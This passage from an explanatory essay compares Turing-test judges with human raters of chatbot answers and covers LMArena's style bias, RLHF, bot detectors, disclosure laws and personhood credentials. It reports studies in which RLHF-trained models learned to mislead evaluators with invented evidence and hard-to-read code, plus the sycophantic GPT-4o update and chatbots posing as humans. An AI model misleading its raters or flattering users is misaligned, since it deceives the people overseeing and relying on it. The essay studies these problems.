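Jones and Bergen accept much of this and describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness. They say Turing saw intelligence as the main thing a machine would lack, so in his day testing for humanlikeness was close to testing for intelligence. Machines have since become good at chess and arithmetic, and judges now look for humour, tone and personality instead.

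"Humanlikeness" needs careful interpretation, however, because judges' idea of how people differ from machines depends on which machines they have met. With a persona, GPT-4.5 fit that idea better than real people did. Hayes and Ford had anticipated this problem, complaining that the game changes from a question about cognition into a test of how well people can tell their own kind from "mechanical imposters".

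The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues have run imitation games between groups of people for about twenty years to see whether an outsider can pass as a member. In a 2006 study, colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch couldn't pass as people who had it. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, whereas perfect pitch is rare and most of us hear little conversation about it. The colour-blind participants had become fluent in a community's way of talking without having the experience that the talk is about.

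Segersven and Henttonen apply this idea to machines. They see the Turing test as a test of whether a system can display credible membership of a particular social world. Passing depends on how fluent the impostor is and how well the judges can recognise a fellow member. This can be a demanding standard. In an earlier imitation game in Finland, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up there found it hard to pass as members of the majority. Segersven and Henttonen therefore think philosophers who dismiss a pass as "surface mimicry" underestimate how much a person has to know to talk like an insider.

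On this reading, judges' mistakes reveal what people in a given place believe about machines, so they are no longer a defect of the test. But one result can have several causes. Segersven and Henttonen list four: the model's competence, its prompt, the markers that members of the group share, and how much the judges know about AI. They attribute their own result largely to the last.

"Membership" describes what the model displayed in Finland better than "intelligence" does, though even that may be generous, since a member of the Finnish majority knows a good deal that never came up in about five questions. This reading also can't defend the test as Turing meant it. The colour-blind players show that people can talk fluently about colour without normal colour vision, so it may also be possible to talk fluently without thinking.

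### The objection also applies to failures

If people are poor judges, we shouldn't trust their verdict of "machine" any more than their verdict of "human". In 1991, a judge mistook a Shakespeare enthusiast for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare, and Hayes and Ford add that her long, well-written paragraphs put off some judges. Students in San Diego lost 69% of their three-party games against GPT-4.5 with a persona. These losses don't show that the students can't think, and a machine's rejection by judges doesn't show that it can't think either. Critics who dismiss passes as gullibility therefore shouldn't cite failures as evidence that machines are stupid.

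Real people provide a baseline for the test because they are the only participants whose intelligence is beyond dispute. In the two-party test of 2024, judges called people human 67% of the time and ELIZA human 22% of the time. If judges would call an intelligent machine human as often as they did a person, and an unintelligent one as often as they did ELIZA, a single verdict of "human" would raise a 10% belief that a machine is intelligent to about 25%. A single verdict of "machine" would lower it to about 4%. Under that assumption, even these judges, who had five minutes and mostly made small talk, would provide some evidence either way.

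Both assumptions make the test look better than it is. A fluent program without understanding could do much better than ELIZA, and an intelligent machine could do much worse than a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which a judge could identify just by asking whether it was a machine.

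## Are human ratings of AI answers open to the same error?

Millions of people have rated chatbots' answers on public websites, far more than have judged a Turing test. Companies advertise the results and use similar ratings to train their models. Nobody asks these raters which answer came from a person, so they can't make the same mistake as the judges. But if they also go by style, they can give a high rating to an answer that sounds right but is wrong.

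### From votes to scores

The best-known rating site is LMArena, which university researchers started in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for one of the answers, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million votes.

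To turn votes into scores, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model a strength β, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The odds of A winning are therefore e raised to the power of that difference. Suppose that A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so A is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above B, and B is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 above C. Even if A and C have never been compared, we can predict that A would beat C at odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. On the scale used for chess ratings, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, A is 191 points above B and 261 above C. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so the site's software looks for the strengths that make all the votes most likely.

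When raters compare two answers, their general leniency cancels out, as it does in a three-party Turing test. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, looking only at pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher over time. But in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Voters had apparently raised their standards as they got used to better models, without changing their minds about which model was better.

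A consistent preference can still be mistaken. If most voters prefer long answers just because they are long, having them compare two answers doesn't correct this bias, just as a second witness didn't help the Finnish judges who trusted slang.

### Length, lists and emojis

Voters do tend to prefer long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group that ran the site added style to the formula:

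$$\ln(\text{odds that } A \text{ wins}) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Here z₁ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and the other three compare the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. The software estimates each γ and the strengths from the votes. The estimated γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

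If z₁ is in standard deviations, as is usual, one extra standard deviation of length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28. The longer answer would win 56% of votes against an equally strong rival, an advantage worth about 43 points. That was enough to change the rankings. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The models had been so close together, with five sharing sixth place, that small changes in score produced large changes in rank.

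The correction treats any advantage that goes with length as a matter of style. But a long answer may be better because it shows its working, as LMSYS admits. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge legal work, similarly notes that good legal answers often need more space because they discuss unusual cases. Style control may therefore penalize useful detail as well as padding.

Evidence about answers with known faults is clearer. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to think well of dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. Bad grammar lowers a chatbot's ratings, while typing errors help it pass as human, but in both cases people judge by style instead of something harder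 to check.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 led to a public dispute about human ratings. The launch announcement, quoted by Willison, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That score put it in second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta had released a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons.

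Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post reprinted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

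The drop from 2nd to 32nd doesn't prove that voters had preferred worse answers. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and someone who wants a chat can reasonably prefer a chattier model. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its score got a different model from the one voters had rated. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena also extends its correction to emojis and emotional tone.

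### Training a model on approval

Developers can also use votes to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of answers and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that it more often produces answers that the reward model scores highly.

Developers want correct answers, but they collect opinions from people in a hurry and then train the language model using a reward model, a program that imitates those opinions. Training can raise the language model's score by exploiting a weakness at either step. If the weakness is only in the reward model, it may do little harm, because people would notice the strange answers that result. It is more worrying if the reward model learned the weakness from people, since they would miss it too. *From Lists to Emojis* found that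 biasing less than 1% of the preference data was enough to introduce a significant bias towards a format.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to run the first direct test of whether training on human ratings makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but few could have read it all, since it was typically about 5,000 tokens (well over 3,000 words). In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

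Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once on people's evaluations of similar arguments and once on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
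|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Like the judges who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona, they would have been right more often if they had reversed their verdicts.

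Laziness doesn't explain this, because evaluators in the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and those in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests.

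### What the later check found

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in this experiment's code when they set out to build on it. They explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story. Neither model had much chance to learn what was correct, so training could teach little beyond sounding persuasive.

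They repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full stories, although cutting them didn't bring back the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell.

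In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argued that many companies cut long texts during training. They also said they had withheld the story on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long document. That is a reasonable description of hurried raters, but it is unusual for the model not to see the story either, and readers of the original paper couldn't have known that it didn't.

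Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three models. For programming, they found a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. So the table still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade them, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that companies trained on user feedback.

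### The flattering update to GPT-4o

One such product was ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

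Human approval misled OpenAI a second time when it tested the update. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because the users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account is better evidence about real products than Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it is less precise. The company called it an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and published no figures for how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The users also weren't necessarily mistaken. Someone who enjoys a compliment and presses thumbs-up has reported their reaction accurately. The company's mistake was to treat that reaction as a measure of whether the answer was good for the user.

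### How much does help reduce the errors?

A Turing test judge can use only the conversation, because looking up the witnesses would defeat the purpose of the test. Raters of AI answers don't have this restriction, so an employer can give them a search engine, a second opinion, a reference answer or an extra hour.

Without help, raters often make mistakes even about plain facts. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers built pairs of long answers in which one was known to be less accurate. Three annotators called 18% of pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in about 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs.

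The most thorough study of aids for raters is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). In it, people checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The raters could search the web and were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and left the 280 hardest sentences to people. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy on those sentences from about 69% to 73%. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Raters tended to go along with the AI, so this helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The best combination, in which several raters saw the evidence and voted,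 brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

Errors fell from 24.9% for an unaided person to 8.7% with the AI and people combined. But the AI decided 85% of the sentences by itself, and adding people removed only about three in ten of the errors left by the AI alone. The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared in a later round, when raters had more practice. By then they were right 82.7% of the time without help, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Some of the gain in unaided accuracy may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

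Online research doesn't always protect raters from being misled. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, then let them research its answers online. People became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, on questions that the model got right 75% of the time, half of the 192 participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Raters with no expertise would be right 75% of the time if they always agreed with such a model, and it is hard for them to do better.

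Another proposal is a debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using scientific and technical topics that few people know much about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single adviser, who was wrong as often as right, left it at around 50%. Groups that combined their verdicts in a weighted vote improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

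Debate did improve judges' accuracy, but from a low base. If there were 92 judges, which would fit the reported percentages, their true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from 47% to 67%, so they may still have done no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

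Even asking people directly about accuracy may not be enough. *Style Over Substance* proposed rating accuracy separately from other qualities instead of giving one overall score. This significantly improved ratings by language models, but not those by crowds of human raters. A person who can't tell that a claim is false will presumably rate it as accurate.

### Which ratings can be checked

Raters do best when the right answer is already known. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a comparison in which annotators saw the reference answer beside two anonymous responses. They had to judge correctness first, and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. Under such rules, raters mostly check each response against the reference, so a confident tone should have little influence.

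Developers can often train a model directly on correctness, without using human approval, when its answers can be checked. Examples include mathematics with known solutions, questions about a document and programs with thorough tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model this way, its answers became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The tests do have to be thorough, though. Their programming task was also checkable, but they had rewarded programs for passing only two easy tests.

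Quick votes on long factual answers, legal advice or research summaries are the most exposed to this error. Voters seldom have the time or knowledge to find out whether these answers are wrong, so length and confidence are likely to sway them. Votes on jokes or poems are less exposed, because there may be no fact to miss and the test is meant to measure what people prefer. Votes on flattering answers are somewhere in between, since users may like the flattery at first and later regret the advice.

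Raters' mistakes are harder to measure than those of Turing test judges. Whoever runs a Turing test knows which witness is the machine and can count the wrong verdicts, which is how critics of the test know that judges are fallible. A site that collects votes on answers to its visitors' own questions has no record of which answers are right. It could create one by including pairs of answers that experts have already checked, some of them with a wrong answer that is longer and better formatted than the right one. The share of voters who chose the wrong answer would show how far to trust the rest of their votes.

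## How can a hidden chatbot be detected if conversation does not reveal it?

Someone who can't tell whether they are chatting with a machine could show the conversation to a friend, another chatbot or a detection program. They could also look for evidence outside the conversation, such as a legal notice, a credential that only people can obtain, or a phone call.

### Bystanders and chatbots as judges

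A friend who reads the messages later can't question whoever sent them. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, found that judges who held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for people who only read the transcripts. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse as judges, at 36.4% and 31.4%.

The readers and the questioners in that study came from different populations. When Rathi and colleagues repeated it in 2025 with students in both roles, the gap shrank to four points, and readers agreed with the original judge in 68% of cases, up from 55%. A friend with a similar background will therefore probably judge about as well as you, but may well make the same mistakes.

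In the repeat, GPT-4o was still significantly less accurate than either group of people, and it judged a GPT-4o witness with an informal prompt to be human more often than it did real people. The very low scores from 2024 are harder to interpret. In the 2025 games, 395 of 616 witnesses were machines, so a judge who called everyone human would have been right 36% of the time. If the 2024 transcripts had a similar mixture, GPT-4's score may reflect little more than a strong bias towards answering "human".

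Those models could only read, but in *When machines judge humanness*, a study at Université Paris Cité, seven chatbots asked their own questions, up to ten in each interview. The judges included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven chatbots. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that each chatbot witness appeared in two versions, one with a short instruction to act human and one as a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes typing errors. That makes 140 interviews with people (7 × 20) and 98 with chatbots (7 × 7 × 2), which matches the published total of 238.

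The judges correctly identified a chatbot in only three of the 98 interviews. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that all three chatbots had the short instruction, and that the judges were right about people in 123 of 140 interviews. The judges therefore called 97% of chatbots human but only 88% of people, which gives a d′ of about −0.70. If they called the other 17 people machines, 17 of their 20 "machine" verdicts were wrong. They were right 53% of the time overall, and would have been right 59% of the time if they had always answered "human".

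The size of the negative d′ is uncertain, because only 20 volunteers took part and one unusual person could account for up to seven of the false accusations. The failure to catch chatbots is much clearer. The three that were caught gave neatly structured answers, and the persona removed this clue. The persona also shortened the average answer to 39 words, compared with 38 for people. ChatGPT asked mostly about emotions and relationships, and Claude about reasoning, but neither approach worked. The judges most often justified their verdicts by how authentic the personality or emotions seemed, and a persona prompt can easily supply both.

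These models date from the first half of 2025. Newer ones may be better judges, but they may also be better at pretending.

Chatbots are better at spotting another chatbot when it isn't trying to hide. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes an experiment by Sophie Körner and her colleagues in Mainz, in which 70 people and seven chatbots wrote short descriptions of themselves in German. Ten human judges correctly identified whether a person or a chatbot had written a text about 83% of the time, and six chatbots did so 67% of the time. The human judges noticed that the chatbots' texts were longer and more stilted, and they did worse when the researchers matched the texts for length. The chatbots were not very good at recognising their own writing.

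### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is usually a classifier, a program that learns from examples already labelled as human or machine. It doesn't have to rely on assumptions about what people are like, so it can avoid some of the mistakes judges make because of false beliefs.

Simple classifiers of this kind beat human judges in most of the tasks in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. People who read conversations recognised 66% of the human contributions but only 47% of the machine ones, a d′ of about 0.34. When the witnesses listed the objects in a photograph, the classifiers recognised 72% of machine answers and 90% of human ones (Antipov, 2026, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*), a d′ of about 1.9. People recognised 63% of the machine answers. Listing objects is very different from chatting, though, so these figures are weak evidence of how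 well a detector would do with ordinary messages.

*ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026) describes a study of X, Bluesky and Reddit in which classifiers told people's replies from those of nine language models with 70–80% accuracy, even after researchers had tuned the models to imitate particular users. Tuning made the models' sentence length and word count more like people's, but differences in emotional tone remained.

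The researchers also found that whatever made a reply harder to detect made it less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. This is a serious problem for social scientists who want to simulate survey respondents, but it matters much less to scammers, who only need to sound human.

Automatic detectors work better on longer texts. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on the same texts they had shown to human judges. The detectors reached 88% accuracy, well above the judges. OpenAI warned that the detector it released in January 2023 was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. On OpenAI's own test set, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and the company withdrew it six months later. Detectors have improved since, but most chat messages are far shorter than 1,000 characters.

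How far a user should trust a warning depends on how common bots are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose 5% of the accounts that contact a user are bots, and a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people. Of 1,000 accounts, 50 are bots, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 people. Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or about one in three. This is the same Bayes' rule calculation as for a pass in the Turing test, with bots in place of intelligent machines and flags in place of passes.

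The detector is much better at reassuring people. It leaves 860 accounts unflagged, and only five of these are bots.

A detector's owner can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone. In the example, d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.10), about 2.56. At the same d′, a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of people would catch 59% of bots, and about three in four flags would be correct.

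| Judge or detector | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 5% are bots | Flags that are right if 50% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 10% | 32% | 90% |
| The example with a stricter threshold | 59% | 1% | 76% | 98% |
| A classifier that is right 75% of the time about bots and people alike | 75% | 25% | 14% | 75% |
| The chatbot judges in Paris | 3% | 12% | 1% | 20% |

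Most experiments use about equal numbers of people and machines, so their results resemble the last column. The same detector will produce far more false accusations on a forum where bots are rare.

Running the detector on several messages helps less than it would if its errors were independent. In the example, two flags in a row would then be right 81% of the time. But someone who writes formally in one message will do so in the next, so the detector can keep wrongly flagging the same person. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but hardly any by American schoolchildren.

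### Laws that make bots identify themselves

A law that requires operators to disclose their chatbots makes detection unnecessary if operators obey it. California passed such a law in 2018.

| | California's SB 1001 | California's SB 243 | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect since | July 2019 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Who must disclose | Anyone who uses a bot online to mislead a person about what it is, in order to deceive them and so encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote | Operators of companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people |
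| When | Whenever a bot would otherwise mislead someone for these purposes | If a reasonable person would believe the chatbot was human. Users known to be minors must always be told, with a reminder at least every three hours by default | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Enforcement | No penalties of its own. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its general law on unfair competition | Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

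SB 1001 has the narrowest scope. It would not have applied to the undisclosed chatbot comments on Reddit, even in California, because the researchers were neither selling anything nor trying to influence an election. It also places no duty on the platforms where bots appear. SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not require "Anna from support" to disclose that it is a chatbot.

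Article 50 would usually cover Anna, since it applies whatever the bot's purpose. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. But the exception for obvious cases could weaken this duty. Most of the volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment identified the program only after someone told them there was one. A company could argue that the signs were obvious, and a regulator could reply that almost nobody had acted on them.

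None of these laws will make a fraudster disclose a chatbot. Someone running a romance scam is already committing a more serious crime, often from another country and under a false name. A disclosure law could still help prosecutors if the scammer were caught, but it wouldn't warn the targets.

### What disclosure changes

Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot can strongly affect what they do. In an experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), a chatbot or a human employee telephoned 6,255 customers of a financial company with a sales offer. When the chatbot did not disclose what it was, it sold as much as experienced employees and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

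Disclosure had a similar effect on cooperation. In an experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), people repeatedly played a game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. Bots were better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but only when participants believed the bots were human. Both results give companies a motive not to disclose their bots, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

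Labels seem to matter less when people are judging an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans machine-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the messages changed people's views. This suggests that labelling the Reddit comments as AI-written might not have made them much less persuasive, though it would have removed the authority gained by posing as a trauma counsellor.

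The sales experiment took place before ChatGPT, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may be less put off by them. It also measured purchases, not whether customers were better off, so some of the lost sales may have been good for the customers.

If honest companies label their bots, people may start to mistake the absence of a label for evidence that an account is human. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with news headlines. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, people became more likely to believe the false ones without warnings.

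### Proving that there is a person

A website could ask users to prove they are human instead of making bots identify themselves. In their 2024 paper *Personhood Credentials*, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way to do this without revealing anyone's name. A personhood credential is a digital token that an issuer, such as a government, gives each person only once.

There are several ways to build such a system. One works like this.

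1. A person visits the issuer and shows that they are real and haven't already enrolled, for example with a passport or an iris scan.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, k, and the issuer signs a credential for it without learning k.
3. When the person joins a website called s, the phone combines k and s to calculate a pseudonym, a long number that stands for this person on this site only.
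4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that the pseudonym came from a validly signed secret without revealing which one.

If F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards, the pseudonym is

$$n = F(k, s)$$

The same person always gets the same pseudonym, n, on the same website, so nobody can use one credential to open a thousand accounts there. On another website s is different, and so is n, so the two sites can't match their users by comparing pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help.

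The most obvious objection is that such a system could be used to track people. Adler and colleagues reply that the cryptography prevents this, since the issuer never learns where a credential is used. This is a good reply about the pseudonyms, but a website may still identify a user by an email address, a payment or an internet connection. The issuer also has to keep enough information about everyone to refuse a second credential, and that record would be valuable to thieves.

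Others worry that a single issuer could refuse a credential to a dissident, and that people without documents might lose access to ordinary websites. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers and keeping other ways to take part. But with five issuers, one person could obtain five credentials, which weakens the limit on accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because five accounts are far fewer than a thousand.

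The best-known deployment is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. World says the Orb deletes the photographs and separate organisations hold fragments of each code, so none of them can read it alone. In 2025 Match Group announced a trial of World's credential with Tinder users in Japan.

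Spain's privacy authority ordered the project to stop collecting data in March 2024, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had gathered there, partly because people had received cryptocurrency in return for their scans. Paying people makes it doubtful that they consented freely. And if the code for someone's iris leaks, the iris is much harder to replace than a stolen password.

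Even a perfect credential wouldn't show who wrote a message, because its owner could let a language model write it or rent the credential to someone else. The scam division in Myanmar had about 300 staff, so it could have obtained about 300 genuine credentials. The system does limit scale, because a swarm of 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 people willing to enrol. That would help a forum much more than a lonely person already talking to a scammer.

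### Checking through another channel

An out-of-band check uses a means of contact that the suspect didn't supply. If "your bank" sends a message, you can call the number printed on your card. If a relative asks for money from a new number, you can call the old one. In December 2024, the FBI recommended looking up the organisation's own number and calling it, and suggested that families agree on a secret word.

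Two incidents from 2024 show why this may work better than looking closely at the caller. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues, then transferred about $25 million to fraudsters. He discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. At Ferrari, someone imitating the chief executive's voice called an executive, who asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

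The Ferrari question worked because the answer was private, so sounding human would not have helped an impostor. These are only anecdotes, and newspapers don't report the many people who checked needlessly or forgot to check.

There is better data on account logins. Google reported in 2019 that, in its study, sending a code to the owner's phone stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing attacks, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A login is much simpler than a conversation, but a determined fraudster on the phone may similarly get past a check by talking the victim out of making it.

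An invented person is harder to check than an impersonated one. Epstein couldn't call a known number for "Ivana" because he knew only what was in her letters, though he could compare them with a weather report. Meeting in person would settle whether someone exists, but scammers tend to make excuses to postpone it. A video call is weaker evidence now that the Arup case has shown it can be faked.

### Honest firms, careless firms and criminals

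The right measure depends on who is running the chatbot.

| Measure | Honest firm | Careless firm | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | Hardly needed | May reveal an unlabelled bot | Works until the criminal changes the prompt or model |
| Disclosure law | Sets a clear rule and stops rivals gaining from silence | Gives it a financial reason to add a notice | Almost no effect |
| Personhood credential | Lets it keep its bots separate from human accounts | Blocks bot accounts that have no person behind them | Limits the number of accounts, unless people rent out their credentials |
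| Call to a known number | Confirms that a message is genuine | Confirms the firm, but not whether a bot wrote the message | Exposes an impersonator, but not an invented stranger |

Disclosure laws probably have the most effect on careless firms, which don't particularly want to deceive anyone but won't add a notice without a reason. For a forum like the one on Reddit, a credential and a disclosure rule would work better together than separately. The credential would limit how many accounts a research team could open, and the rule would give moderators clear grounds to ban any account that posted machine-written comments.

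Most of these measures don't catch a romance scammer with an invented identity. A target could still refuse to send money or install an investment app when asked by anyone they have never met. This works equally well whether the scammer is a language model or a trafficked worker with a script, so the target doesn't need to know which it is.
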